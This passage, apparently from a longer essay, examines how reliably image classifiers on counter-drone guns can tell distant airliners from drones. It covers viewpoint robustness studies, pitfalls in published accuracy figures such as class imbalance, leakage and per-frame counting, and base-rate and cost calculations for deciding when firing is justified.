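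That number combines the effects of angle and distance, because many of the random images also showed the object far away and small. The same study separated these effects by starting with images the classifier got right and changing one thing at a time. Tilting the object's nose up or down caused an error in 83% of cases. Changing only its distance caused an error in 81%, which is at least as worrying for a camera watching aircraft.

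*ObjectNet* (2019), by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, tested classifiers on real photographs. The researchers asked people to photograph household objects in their own homes, and assigned each object a random rotation, a background and a viewpoint. Leading classifiers performed 40–45% worse than on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. A reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), objected that the test had used whole cluttered scenes instead of single objects. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), Borji found that classifying each object in isolation substantially reduced the drop. The original figure therefore reflects the effect of background as well as viewing angle.

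Newer models have largely closed this gap. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 88.2% on ObjectNet and 85.4% on ImageNet for a network trained on 5.4 billion captioned images. The comparison is rough because the two datasets share only 113 kinds of object, but accuracy clearly no longer drops as much as it did with older models.

A more controlled test gave mixed results. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people, five image networks and several vision-language models (large models that answer questions about pictures). They showed 51 objects upright and then rotated, with two labels to choose from each time, so guessing would score 50%.

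| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People with unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People given 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The test was somewhat unfair to the networks, because nearly half of the rotated images were ones that another network had already got wrong. On the rest, the best of the five reached 82% and people were almost perfect. Gemini's result shows that the weakness isn't inherent in neural networks, though Ollikka and colleagues could not establish why it did so well. Many of the images that were hard for people who saw them only briefly showed the object with its long axis pointing towards the viewer, as in a head-on view of an aircraft.

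Those vision-language models are now a few generations old, and most newer tests ask for something other than the name of an object:

- In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), twelve models noticed that an object had turned 87.8% of the time on average, but systematically failed to estimate by how much.
- *MultiView-Bench* (2026) required models to combine several views. On its real-world task, Claude Sonnet 5 got 51% right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 49%.
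- *AdaLoop* (2026) used visual puzzles such as jigsaws and folding, with a second set outside the range of the first. GPT-6 Astra went from 92.6% to 80.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. The models had no special training on either set, so the second may simply be harder.

Image networks without language still lose accuracy as the viewpoint moves away from familiar examples. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested several of them on marking out objects from new angles, and found that accuracy fell gradually in some and sharply in others.

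None of these tests involved aircraft a dozen pixels wide. They suggest that robustness to viewing angle has improved a lot since 2019 but still varies widely between models, so a supplier can't cite progress in the field as evidence about its own classifier.

### The Air Force's confident mistake

In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported what happened when the view changed for an experimental target-recognition program, as described by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. The program first received data from a sensor searching for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

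The 90% figure was the program's own confidence while it was getting most answers wrong. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. He gave no measured accuracy for the original conditions, so his account doesn't support the version people sometimes tell, in which accuracy fell from 90% to 25%.

The case is weak evidence. The report doesn't identify the program or give the number of images it processed, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the angle may not be the only cause of the mistakes. The case is still a useful warning about thresholds, because a threshold of 0.80 would have let most of the mistakes through if the scores were typically near 0.9.

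### Shortcuts

Changing the sensor could matter so much because a classifier may not learn what its designers intended. Training adjusts the classifier to lower a penalty, and any regularity in the images that helps lower it can be learned. Researchers call it shortcut learning when the classifier relies on a regularity unrelated to the object.

Suppose a company collects airliner pictures from plane-spotters and drone pictures from its own trials. The spotters used long lenses on sunny days. The trials used a surveillance camera under a grey sky, with the drones far enough away to need heavy enlargement. Several rules now separate the classes almost perfectly, and none of them requires recognising an aircraft:

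- Blue sky means airliner and grey sky means drone.
- A sharp image means airliner and a blurry one means drone.
- The grain and colour of one camera mean airliner, and those of the other mean drone.

If the test images come from the same two sources, the classifier will score very well. But suppose the company installs it beside the surveillance camera, and an airliner passes 10 km away under cloud. The crop will be grey, blurred by enlargement and full of the camera's grain, so the classifier will label the airliner a drone under all three rules. A careless choice of training images can therefore make the classifier systematically mistake distant airliners for drones, which they already resemble more than other airliners do.

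The example is invented, but classifiers' reliance on the background is well documented. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* notes that some popular image datasets are so biased that networks can name an object even after it has been removed from the picture. *PeRFception* (2022) used heat maps to find which parts of an image determined a classifier's answer, and in many outdoor scenes it was the background. Varying the background in half of the training steps improved accuracy, but varying it in every step did not.

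Even when a network uses the object itself, it may rely on the wrong part. Ollikka and colleagues describe a rotated stretcher that the image networks labelled a matchstick, possibly because its legs look like matchsticks. They tentatively suggest that networks rely more than people do on details and less on overall structure. A 12-pixel image loses those details and keeps little more than the overall structure.

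### Why unfamiliar input can get a high score

The threshold catches some errors on strange images, but others score too high to be caught. In tests by Alcorn and colleagues, the median score was 0.41 for correct labels and 0.21 for wrong ones, but many wrong labels scored above 0.7, and these were spread over 797 classes.

The scoring formula helps explain this. Training places boundaries between the classes, and the score depends on which side of a boundary an image falls and how far away it is, not on whether the image resembles any training image. An image unlike anything in the training set can therefore fall far from every boundary and receive a score close to 1.

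In the earlier softmax example, raw numbers of 2 for drone and 1, 0 and −1 for the other classes gave a drone score of 0.64. Each raw number is a weighted sum of features the network calculates from the image. If glare or an odd texture makes every feature three times as strong, the raw numbers can become 6, 3, 0 and −3. The drone score then rises to 0.95, although the image contains no better evidence of a drone.

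Designers can add a separate check that measures how far an image lies from the training data and withholds the label if it is too far. Alcorn and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can't simply decline to classify an object in its path, because it still has to steer. A gun can be set to hold fire when the label is withheld, but some drones will then get through. The check will also make mistakes. For example, it would pass a blurred airliner that resembles the drones in the training set, because that image lies close to the training data.

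### Whether more data or larger models solve the problem

Suppliers can reasonably reply that these are weaknesses of small models with narrow training sets, and some of the evidence supports them. A larger model trained on far more data closed most of the ObjectNet gap, and Gemini came within about a percentage point of people on rotated objects.

More training images alone don't reliably solve the problem, however. One of the five networks in the rotation test had learned from 3.6 billion images but scored only 70.1% on rotated objects. Dinh and Deny (2026) write in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* that recognition is still difficult for poses, scales and positions that were rare in training. They propose an alternative design that learns how objects transform, but have demonstrated it only on simple images of handwritten digits.

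How much added training data helps depends on whether it covers the objects the system will have to identify. Alcorn and colleagues retrained an older classifier, AlexNet, on the awkward poses it had misclassified. Its error rate on those 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same classes, the error rate fell only to 89.2%, and the classifier gave a third of the images a wrong label with a score above 0.7.

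This result is more encouraging for airliners than it first appears. Airliners come in a limited number of types, whose shapes are public, so engineers can render every one from every angle. They can also put the system's own camera near an airport, record thousands of passes, and label them with flight-tracking data. Recording drones with the same camera in the same weather would also remove several of the shortcuts. A supplier therefore has little excuse for not having a large collection of images of distant, head-on airliners. Defense One notes that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get.

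Drones are the harder of the two classes because new designs keep appearing. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who argues that the battlefield will always be more varied than the data sample used to build and verify a system. An opponent may also try to deceive the classifier, and good results on ordinary images are weak evidence that it would still work.

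More training cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. If a head-on airliner and a head-on drone both produce the same grey dot, even a perfect classifier can only give the label that was more common among such dots in training. The remaining option is to withhold a label until the object spans enough pixels. If the minimum is 30 pixels, a system using the camera described above can't label the 3-metre drone until it is 346 metres away, which leaves about three seconds at 400 km/h. A lens with four times the focal length extends that to nearly 1.4 km and twelve seconds, but it narrows the view from 60 degrees to about 16, so the system needs a radar or a second camera to aim it.

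## Reading published accuracy figures

A supplier can often cite a published study in which a similar classifier identified more than 90% of images correctly. Even if that figure is correct, it may not show how well the classifier identifies airliners. Before relying on it, a reader should check whether accuracy on airliners was lower than the average, whether the airliners and drones spanned the same number of pixels, whether the test images were new to the classifier, and whether accuracy was calculated per frame or per pass.

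Four studies show how much the answers matter:

- Chatterjee and Zaman (2026), in *Towards Airborne Object Detection*, tested one network on two collections of cropped images. AVD has 8,458 images and comes from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. AODTA has 10,279, which they gathered from four public datasets.
- Sabziyan Varnousfaderani, Shihab and King (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety*, built classifiers to help prevent bird strikes. For the first stage they used 2,400 photographs of flying birds and 2,400 of aircraft.
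- Laroca, dos Santos and Menotti (2025), in *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation*, described their entry to the 2025 Drone-vs-Bird challenge, a contest in finding drones in video. The organisers supplied 77 videos.
- Svanström, Alonso-Fernandez and Englund (2022), in *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities*, filmed airplanes, birds, drones and helicopters around three Swedish airports, with an ordinary camera and an infrared one. With some added footage from YouTube, they had 650 clips of ten seconds each.

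| Images | Classes | Object size | Test set | Headline result | Airplanes labelled drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVD | Airplane, drone, helicopter, UAV | Not stated | 844 images | 83% accuracy | 23 of 23 |
| AODTA | Airplane, bird, drone, helicopter | Not stated | 7,844 images | 96% accuracy | 12 to 28 of 1,961 |
| Bird-strike photographs | Bird, aircraft | Not stated | 480 images | 100% accuracy | Does not count as an error |
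| Drone-vs-Bird videos | Drone, bird | Not stated | 7 videos | 0.739 average precision | No airplane class |
| Swedish clips, ordinary camera | Airplane, bird, drone, helicopter | Three size ranges | 60 clips | 81% precision, 76% recall | At most 11% of distant frames |

The airplane classes are not limited to airliners (AVD's includes military aircraft), so the last column only approximates the airliner-as-drone error. Several entries in that column are back-calculated from other published figures.

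### When an average hides the airliners

Chatterjee and Zaman's network correctly labelled 83% of the AVD test images. But it labelled all 23 airplanes "UAV", another word for a drone, along with all 27 helicopters and all 90 objects in a separate class called "drone". UAVs made up 704 of the 844 test images, so a program that always answered "UAV" would have labelled one more image correctly than the network did.

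The network also graded each object as a low, medium or high threat, and it misclassified all 23 low-threat objects. The paper reports these results and attributes them to the unequal class sizes, but a reader who looked only at the 83% figure would miss them.

For AODTA, Chatterjee and Zaman gave every class the same number of images, and accuracy rose to 96%. Most papers print two figures for each class that let a reader work back to the errors behind such a number. Recall is the share of a class's objects that receive the right label. Precision is the share of the objects given a label that really belong to that class. Each class here has 1,961 test images, so the steps are:

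- Drone recall is 0.9913, which means 1,944 drones got the right label. Drone precision is 0.8644, so the network used the label "drone" 1,944 / 0.8644, or about 2,249 times. About 305 of those objects were not drones.
- The network mislabelled 276 helicopters and 17 birds. Even if it called all of them drones, that makes 293, and the other 12 must be airplanes.
- It mislabelled 28 airplanes in total, so the number it called drones cannot be higher than that.

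The network therefore labeled between 0.6% and 1.4% of the airplanes as drones, and at most 2 of the 1,961 drones as airplanes. About nine in ten of its 338 errors were other objects labeled as drones. For a weapon that fires on drones, this is the worst kind of error, and the 96% accuracy figure does not show it.

An average can also hide a difference within a class. Suppose a supplier tests a classifier on 10,000 passes, with these invented results:

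| Object | Passes | Labelled drone | Other wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near airliner | 3,600 | 4 | 8 |
| Distant airliner | 400 | 40 | 4 |
| Drone | 4,000 | 3,916 (correct) | 84 |
| Helicopter | 1,000 | 15 | 15 |
| Bird | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |

The classifier made 200 errors, so its accuracy is 98%. But it labelled 40 of the 400 distant airliners as drones, which is 10%. Across all airliners, the share labelled as drones is only 1.1%, because near airliners outnumber distant ones nine to one. If the supplier had left out the distant airliners, accuracy would have risen only to 98.4%. At a site where every airliner passes at long range, the relevant error rate is 10%.

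An accuracy figure does not count confusion between drones and airliners if both belong to the same class. Sabziyan Varnousfaderani and colleagues report 100% accuracy in separating birds from aircraft, but their aircraft class contains fixed-wing aircraft, helicopters and drones. An airliner that the network could not distinguish from a drone would still count as correct. This grouping is reasonable in a study of bird strikes, where the aim is to identify birds, but citing the 100% in support of a counter-drone gun would be a serious mistake.

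### When the airliners are larger in the picture than the drones

If a test set contains close-up airliners and distant drones, it doesn't test whether the classifier can distinguish them when they look alike. Neither of the 2026 studies gives the objects' original size in pixels. Chatterjee and Zaman resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels, but this doesn't reproduce the difficulty of identifying distant aircraft. A large, sharp photograph shrunk to 32 pixels still shows clean edges, whereas an aircraft that spanned 12 pixels in the original image is a blur when enlarged. Each AODTA class also came from a different dataset, so the network could have learned to recognise the datasets instead of the aircraft.

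The Swedish recordings are much better in this respect. Svanström, Alonso-Fernandez and Englund (2021), in *A dataset for multi-sensor drone detection*, sorted the clips into three ranges by how many pixels wide the object would be in the infrared image. They assumed an airplane is 20 metres across and a drone 0.4 metres, so an airplane at 1,000 metres falls on the same boundary as a drone at 20 metres. The results below are recall values.

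| Width in the infrared image | Airplane's distance | Drone's distance | Airplanes, ordinary camera | Airplanes, infrared | Drones, ordinary camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 15 pixels | Under 1 km | Under 20 m | 74% | 87% | 95% |
| 5 to 15 pixels | 1 to 3 km | 20 to 60 m | 73% | 70% | 80% |
| Under 5 pixels | Over 3 km | Over 60 m | 78% | 40% | 55% |

The ordinary camera's images have twice as many pixels across about the same view, so the widths there are roughly double.

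With the ordinary camera, recall falls steeply with distance for drones but not at all for airplanes. Svanström and colleagues explain that distant airplanes often trailed contrails, which gave the detector something much larger than the aircraft to recognise. The infrared results, where recall for airplanes more than halves, are probably a better guide to performance without contrails. Contrails form mostly in the cold air at cruising height, and an airliner approaching a runway normally leaves none. The 78% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for airliners low enough for a gun to reach.

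The match between the classes has other limits. An Airbus A320 is nearly twice as wide as the assumed airplane, so at the same distance it would span nearly twice as many pixels. All three drones in the dataset are quadcopters, the largest 0.4 metres from motor to motor. A fixed-wing drone would be harder to distinguish from an airliner because their outlines are similar.

Laroca and colleagues don't give drone widths either, but their results show how much size matters. Their detector shrinks every frame to 640 pixels wide, which can leave a distant drone too small to find. So they also ran the detector on four overlapping pieces of each frame, where a drone spans nearly twice as many pixels.

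Laroca and colleagues scored drone detection by average precision, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall across thresholds. The overall score rose from 0.552 with whole frames alone to 0.739 when enlarged pieces of the frames were added. In one video it rose from 0.012 to 0.449. In another, with a rocky hillside behind the drone, it fell from 0.741 to 0.499 because the enlarged rocks and bushes looked like drones. The researchers write that they sometimes made the same mistake when looking at those patches. With the pieces added, scores for the seven videos ranged from 0.449 to 0.989, so the average across them is a poor guide to any one video.

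### When the test images are not really new

A classifier can memorise its training images, so if near-copies of the test images get into the training set, which engineers call leakage, the reported accuracy can overstate how well the classifier identifies new images.

Leakage happens very easily with video. In the earlier example, an airliner 10 km away crossed the view at 69 pixels per second. At 25 frames per second, it moves less than 3 pixels between frames and hardly changes otherwise. Suppose an engineer pools all the frames and randomly assigns 80% to training and 20% to testing. A test frame has no immediate neighbour in the training set only if both neighbours also go to testing, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test frames are nearly identical to a frame the classifier was trained on.

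The remedy is to keep each video entirely in either the training set or the test set. Svanström and colleagues did this with their clips, using 120 from each camera for training and 60 for testing. But they had cut longer recordings into ten-second clips, and they don't say whether two clips of the same flight could end up in different sets.

Altered copies of single images can leak too. AODTA started with 6,538 airplane images but only 428 bird images, and Chatterjee and Zaman added rotated, flipped and rescaled copies until each class had 6,538. The test set includes 1,961 bird images, over four times the number of original bird photographs, so most of them must be copies. The paper doesn't say whether the images were split before or after the copying. If they were split after, nearly every bird image in the test set has another version of the same photograph in the training set, because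 each bird photograph has about 15 versions. Each drone photograph has about three. The airplanes needed no copies, so their recall is less suspect than the other classes'.

The choice of test videos can also favour the classifier. Laroca and colleagues held back 7 of the 77 videos for testing, then swapped videos between the two groups after seeing how the network performed. They wanted a varied set and disclosed the swaps, but their score of 0.739 is not an independent result. The challenge organisers prevent this by withholding the labels of the final test videos. Laroca and colleagues' entry finished in the top three on those videos, which is better evidence of its quality, although the ranking doesn't show how often it made errors.

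A new network can look better than it is when it is compared with one that scored poorly. Chatterjee and Zaman compare their network with ResNet-50, a widely used older design, which scored 25% on four equally sized classes, no better than guessing. Sabziyan Varnousfaderani and colleagues got 92.8% on 25 classes with a network closely related to ResNet-50, so the low score is probably due to how Chatterjee and Zaman trained or tested ResNet-50. They also tested the two networks on different numbers of images, 5,228 for ResNet-50 and 7,844 for their own.

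Labels also need checking. Laroca and colleagues found two challenge videos in which the marked drone positions were badly misaligned with the frames, so some apparent misses were labeling errors.

The most convincing test of a detector uses images from a different source than its training images. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldUAV*, trained a drone detector partly on a collection called DUT Anti-UAV. Its average precision, the same kind as in the Drone-vs-Bird entry, was 0.957 on that collection's test images and 0.837 on a collection it had not trained on. The second collection may simply be harder, but a system at a new site also has to handle images from a new source.

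### When a study counts frames instead of passes

All of the headline results so far are measured per image or frame. A weapon fires at an aircraft, so the rate that matters is the share of passes in which the system misidentifies the aircraft. That share can differ greatly from the error rate per image or frame.

In the Swedish clips, for example, the test set for the ordinary camera has 18,773 frames, spread fairly evenly over four classes and three size ranges, or about 1,564 for each combination. In the distant range, drone recall was 55.2% and drone precision 83.8%. The same steps as before give about 863 correctly labelled drone frames and about 167 false "drone" labels. If all 167 were airplanes, the detector mistook about 11% of distant airplane frames for drones. The rate could be zero, because birds, helicopters and badly placed boxes also count as false drone labels. The maximum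 is about 20% and 24% for the two closer ranges.

Those 1,564 airplane frames come from only five clips, and the 11% per-frame error rate doesn't show how the 167 errors are spread across them. If all the errors are in one clip, the detector called the airplane a drone for about half of that clip and made no such errors in the other four. If they are spread evenly, it made the mistake in about 33 frames (roughly a second) of every clip.

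Counting frames also gives more weight to long passes. Suppose nine airliners each stay in view for a minute and the system labels them correctly throughout, but it labels a tenth, visible for six seconds, as a drone. The error rate is 1.1% by frame but 10% by pass. Short passes are often the difficult ones, since the system gets few images of an aircraft that comes out of cloud for only a few seconds.

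A study that counts errors by pass needs a rule for when a pass counts as an error. Svanström and colleagues used a similar approach for drones, with a system that combined the cameras with a microphone. They counted 73 occasions on which a drone was continuously in view, and the system gave the label "drone" at some point in 78% of them. This rule is generous for drones because one correct label is enough for success. It would be strict for airliners, since a single "drone" label would make the whole pass an error. A fair rule for a weapon would count a pass as an error if the airliner ever met all the conditions for firing. Svanström and colleagues could not thoroughly test the complete system on airplanes because the pandemic had emptied the airports.

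Collision-avoidance researchers have long counted this way. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) reports how far away a camera system detected another aircraft in each head-on encounter, and how many false alarms the system raised per hour. When the system had to detect an aircraft in 31 successive frames before reporting it, it raised no false alarms and its average detection distance was 1,560 metres. A counter-drone study could report airliner passes in the same way.

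### What later researchers did with the older recordings

*Real-Time Drone Detection and Tracking With Visible, Thermal and Acoustic Sensors* (2020) introduced the Swedish dataset, which includes both drones and airplanes, the two classes a counter-drone gun has to tell apart. Later work has mostly left out the airplanes. Laroca and colleagues used 114 drone videos and 51 bird videos from the dataset but excluded the airplanes and helicopters. Raghavan and colleagues built AVID from the same footage and kept only birds and drones.

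Both choices suited the task of telling drones from birds, which is the focus of most of this research. Many drone datasets contain nothing that could be confused with a drone. Liu and colleagues list 15 public datasets, real and synthetic, and mark eight as having no distractor objects.

*AirTrack* (2022) used Amazon's Airborne Object Tracking data, released in 2021 for a contest, to train a system that lets an aircraft spot others in flight. The paper describes about 5,000 two-minute flight sequences with more than 3.3 million labelled frames. Some labels include the distance to the other aircraft, and the middle half of these distances are between 600 and 2,000 metres.

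*Long Range Object-Level Monocular Depth Estimation for UAVs* (2023) used part of the dataset to train a network that estimates distance from a single camera, and found that some of the labelled distances under 10 metres were wrong. Both projects deal with detecting other aircraft and estimating their distance, not with telling an airliner from a small drone. The distance labels could still help someone collect airplane images of a chosen pixel size.

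### What a reader can still infer

None of these studies or datasets reports how often, per pass, a system mistakes an airliner for a drone when both appear at the same size in pixels. Someone may have published that figure elsewhere, but a supplier who relies on it should be able to name the source.

The published numbers support some weaker conclusions. The AVD result proves that a classifier can call every airplane a drone and still have a respectable accuracy. The AODTA result suggests that a recent network can still mistake about one airplane in a hundred for a drone, even with curated images and balanced classes. That rate may not be a best case, since a larger network might do better, and it may not be typical, since distant airliners are probably harder to identify.

 

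Accuracy figures also depend on the threshold. All the Swedish results above are for a threshold of 0.5. When Svanström and colleagues raised it to 0.8 for the infrared camera, precision averaged 99.9%, but the detector found only 11% of the objects and 0.2% of the distant ones. An error rate or detection rate measured at one threshold therefore can't be quoted for a weapon that uses another.

A first estimate of the missing figure would not be hard to get. The Swedish clips are public, and 25 of those from the ordinary camera show distant airplanes. Anyone with a classifier trained on other footage could run it on those 25 and count the clips in which an airplane would have met the conditions for firing. With so few clips, the estimate would be rough, and finding no errors could be luck.

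## Setting the error rate that can be tolerated before a system may fire

Suppose a supplier reports that its system labels one airliner pass in 1,000 as a drone. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how many airliners and hostile drones fly past the site, which the supplier doesn't control. At an airport, airliners outnumber hostile drones so heavily that a classifier with a small error rate can still be wrong nearly every time it labels something a drone.

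### From an error rate to the chance that a label is right

At a hypothetical airport, 800 airliners a day, or 292,000 a year, pass through the camera's view. Two hostile drones a year also pass, and the system labels 95% of them "drone". This example leaves out birds, helicopters and harmless drones for now.

If two hostile drones appear in an average year and the system correctly labels 95% of them, it labels an average of 1.9 a year correctly. If it also mistakes an airliner for a drone once in every 1,000 passes, it labels 292 airliners "drone" over 292,000 passes a year. Only 1.9 of the 293.9 "drone" labels, or 0.6%, are correct.

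Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. There are two ways to work out the chance that an object is a drone and also gets the label "drone". One is to multiply the chance that the object is a drone by the chance that a drone gets the label. The other is to multiply the chance that any object gets the label by the chance that a labelled object is a drone. Both must give the same answer, so

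P(drone given label) = P(drone) × P(label given drone) / P(label)

P(drone) is the base rate. P(label) includes both correct and false labels, so it equals P(drone) × P(label given drone) + P(airliner) × P(label given airliner).

The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after the label = odds before the label × detection rate / error rate

Before the system labels an aircraft a drone, the odds that it is one are 2 to 292,000, or 1 to 146,000. The label multiplies those odds by 0.95 / 0.001, which is 950. That is strong evidence by most standards, but it only raises the odds to 1 to 154.

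| Airliner-as-drone error rate | Airliners labelled drone per year | Average time between them | "Drone" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 passes | 2,920 | 3 hours | 0.07% |
| 1 per 1,000 | 292 | 30 hours | 0.6% |
| 1 per 10,000 | 29 | 12.5 days | 6% |
| 1 per 100,000 | 2.9 | 4 months | 39% |
| 1 per million | 0.29 | 3.4 years | 87% |
| 1 per 10 million | 0.029 | 34 years | 98.5% |
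| 3.4 per billion | 0.001 | 1,000 years | 99.95% |

The top row roughly matches the result for Chatterjee and Zaman's network on its balanced test set, although that result was per image rather than per pass.

At one error per million, 87% of the labels are right, but the system still labels an airliner "drone" about once every 3.4 years, or nearly nine times in 30 years.

To expect only one error in 1,000 years, the airport needs an error rate of 1 in 292,000,000 passes, or about 3.4 per billion. No supplier can demonstrate that rate only by observing passing airliners.

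The error rate in the table is an average over the conditions at the site. Suppose a system makes one error per million passes in clear air and one per 10,000 in haze, and haze covers 5% of passes. The average is about six per million, or 1.7 mislabelled airliners a year, and 84% of those errors happen in haze. Forbidding the system to fire in haze would remove most of the danger and reduce protection only slightly.

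A correct label can still lead to shooting down a harmless drone, because most drones are harmless. If 200 harmless drones a year also fly past the airport, the system correctly labels about 190 of them "drone", and only 1% of the drones it labels correctly belong to attackers. The New Republic's *Airspace Shut Down After U.S. Government Shoots Its Own Drone* recounts that in February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone that belonged to Customs and Border Protection, the American border agency. A joint statement by the agencies involved called the drone "seemingly threatening".

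### How many drones there really are

The airport example assumes two hostile drones a year. A real airport would have trouble estimating that number, as Denmark found after the drone sightings of September 2025.

After a nine-month investigation, the Danish police announced on 25 June 2026 that they could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had caused the closure of Copenhagen Airport, according to Reuters' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026). People across Denmark had reported more than 7,000 incidents over several days, and the police had not confirmed a drone in any of them, according to EFE's *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto* (2026).

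The armed forces had reached a different conclusion about their own sites. Forsvarskommandoen counted just under 200 reports from military units between 22 September and 6 October, and concluded from soldiers' observations and technical information that "several" of the cases involved drones. It also accepted that some reports did not involve drones, including one of a possible glider.

These findings can both be right, since they mostly concern different places and the police were looking for proof. B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) reports that investigators in one police district went through radar and phone data, surveillance video and witness statements but couldn't settle the question either way. According to Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* (2026), Søren Thomassen, who led the Copenhagen investigation, said witness accounts and a few radar echoes still pointed to activity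 the police couldn't explain. The armed forces have not published the technical information behind their conclusion, so outsiders can't check it.

The police confirmed none of the 7,000 reported drones. How strongly this suggests that there were hardly any real drones depends on how often the police could have confirmed one that was there, and they admitted that they had lacked suitable equipment. If the reports were separate incidents and the police could confirm one real drone in ten, 30 real drones would have produced no confirmations only about 4% of the time, so the true number was probably below 30, or 0.4% of the reports. If they could confirm only one in 1,000, even 3,000 real drones would have produced no confirmations about as often.

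The Danish figures don't provide a base rate, even after a nine-month investigation. Forsvarskommandoen concedes that before and during the operation it had no clear picture of the normal level of drone activity over its sites. It also notes that reports increased in the same period as it sent out extra soldiers to watch the sky. The increase could reflect more drones or just more people watching for them.

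These reports all came from people, so they can't be used to estimate a classifier's error rate. Those people also already thought they had seen a drone. Drones must have made up a much smaller share of all the objects in the sky, most of which nobody reported, than of the objects in these reports.

Many witnesses evidently mistook airliners for drones during a wave of sightings on the US East Coast in late 2024. The FBI received 5,000 tips and judged fewer than 100 worth pursuing, according to FLYING's *Officials Believe Many Drone Sightings Are ‘Cases of Mistaken Identity’*. When officials mapped the sightings, the densest areas matched the approach paths to Newark, Kennedy and LaGuardia airports. Meanwhile, Donald Trump, then president-elect, called for the authorities to "shoot them down!!!" Not every report was mistaken, as the military confirmed sightings by trained staff at two bases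 in New Jersey.

Anyone approving a weapon should therefore repeat the calculation with several guesses for the number of hostile drones. If one appears near the airport every five years instead of two a year, the share of "drone" labels that are correct falls from 87% to 39% at one error per million. The number of airliners labelled "drone" stays the same because it depends only on traffic and the error rate, so it is the safer number to limit.

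### When a shot is worth the risk

Even a label that is 98.5% likely to be right may not justify a shot, because the two possible mistakes have such different costs. Let p be the chance that the target is a hostile drone. If it is one, a shot saves some number of lives on average. If it is an airliner, the shot kills some number of people. Firing saves more lives than it costs when

p × lives saved > (1 − p) × lives lost

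Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the lives saved gives the firing rule:

p / (1 − p) > lives lost / lives saved

The left side is the odds that the target is a drone. Suppose a wrong shot kills 150 people and a correct one saves one life on average. An average of one life is plausible because many hostile drones carry only a camera. It is also the average for a drone with a 1% chance of killing 100 people. The odds must then exceed 150 to 1, so p must be above 99.3%.

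At the airport, one error per million passes gives odds of 6.5 to 1 that a "drone" label is correct. If the gun fired at every "drone" label and every wrong shot killed 150 people, it would save 1.9 lives a year and kill about 44 people. To reach odds of 150 to 1, the system can make no more than one error per 23 million passes, or one every 79 years. At that rate it would kill as many people as it saved, so the limit should be stricter.

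The rule has to hold for each target, and an average over all labels can hide the bad ones. Take a system that produces strong labels, with high scores, and weak ones that barely pass the threshold (these figures are invented):

| Label | Drones per year | Airliners per year | Odds of a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.8 | 0.002 | 900 to 1 |
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 to 1 |
| All | 1.9 | 0.012 | 158 to 1 |

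The system passes the test overall but fails it on every weak label. Holding fire when the label is weak would give up the 0.1 lives a year that those shots save, but it would prevent the 1.5 deaths they cause.

The number of lives saved should be counted relative to the next-best response, such as closing the runway or moving people indoors, minus the number of people that stray bullets and falling wreckage would kill. At a crowded airport the result can be negative, and then firing isn't justified however likely the target is to be a drone. On the night of the Copenhagen closure, officials believed that a skilled pilot was flying two or three large drones over the airport, but they chose not to shoot, partly because it was full of passengers, according to Associated Press' *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). The police could not later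 confirm that there had been any drones, which strengthens the case for that decision.

A large allowance for the chance that the gun would miss is hard to justify, because the gun is designed to hit drones and an airliner is a much larger target. Some designers may still want to include one. If a burst would bring down an airliner only one time in ten, the average toll would fall from 150 to 15, and the required odds would also fall by a factor of ten.

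The rule counts every death equally. Many people think killing passengers is worse than failing to stop someone else's attack, and anyone who agrees should set the required odds that the target is a drone higher than the formula gives.

### An armed drone and a full stadium

The threshold is lower beside a stadium during a match if a hostile drone there would be armed and shooting it down would save 50 lives on average. The required odds then fall from 150:1 to 3:1, so the gun may fire when p is above 75%.

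Attacks on stadiums are also much rarer than nuisance flights near airports, so the weapon is harder to approve than this suggests. Suppose the stadium holds 30 three-hour matches a year, under the same air traffic as before. About 100 airliners pass during each match, or 3,000 a year. If an armed drone attacks once in 100 years, the system correctly labels an average of 0.0095 attackers a year. For correctly labeled attackers to outnumber mislabeled airliners by 3 to 1, the system can mislabel no more than about 0.003 airliners a year, or one per 950,000 passes. The tolerable error rate is still close to one in a million, although each correct shot is worth 50 times as much.

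A warning can change the tolerable error rate far more than the crowd does. Suppose the police learn that somebody has launched an armed drone at the stadium, and they estimate a 50% chance that it will arrive within the hour. About 33 airliners will pass in that hour. Even with one error per 1,000 passes, the odds that an object labelled as a drone is the armed drone rather than an airliner are 0.475 to 0.033, or about 14 to 1. This rule would therefore allow the system to fire using the same classifier that was far too unreliable at the airport.

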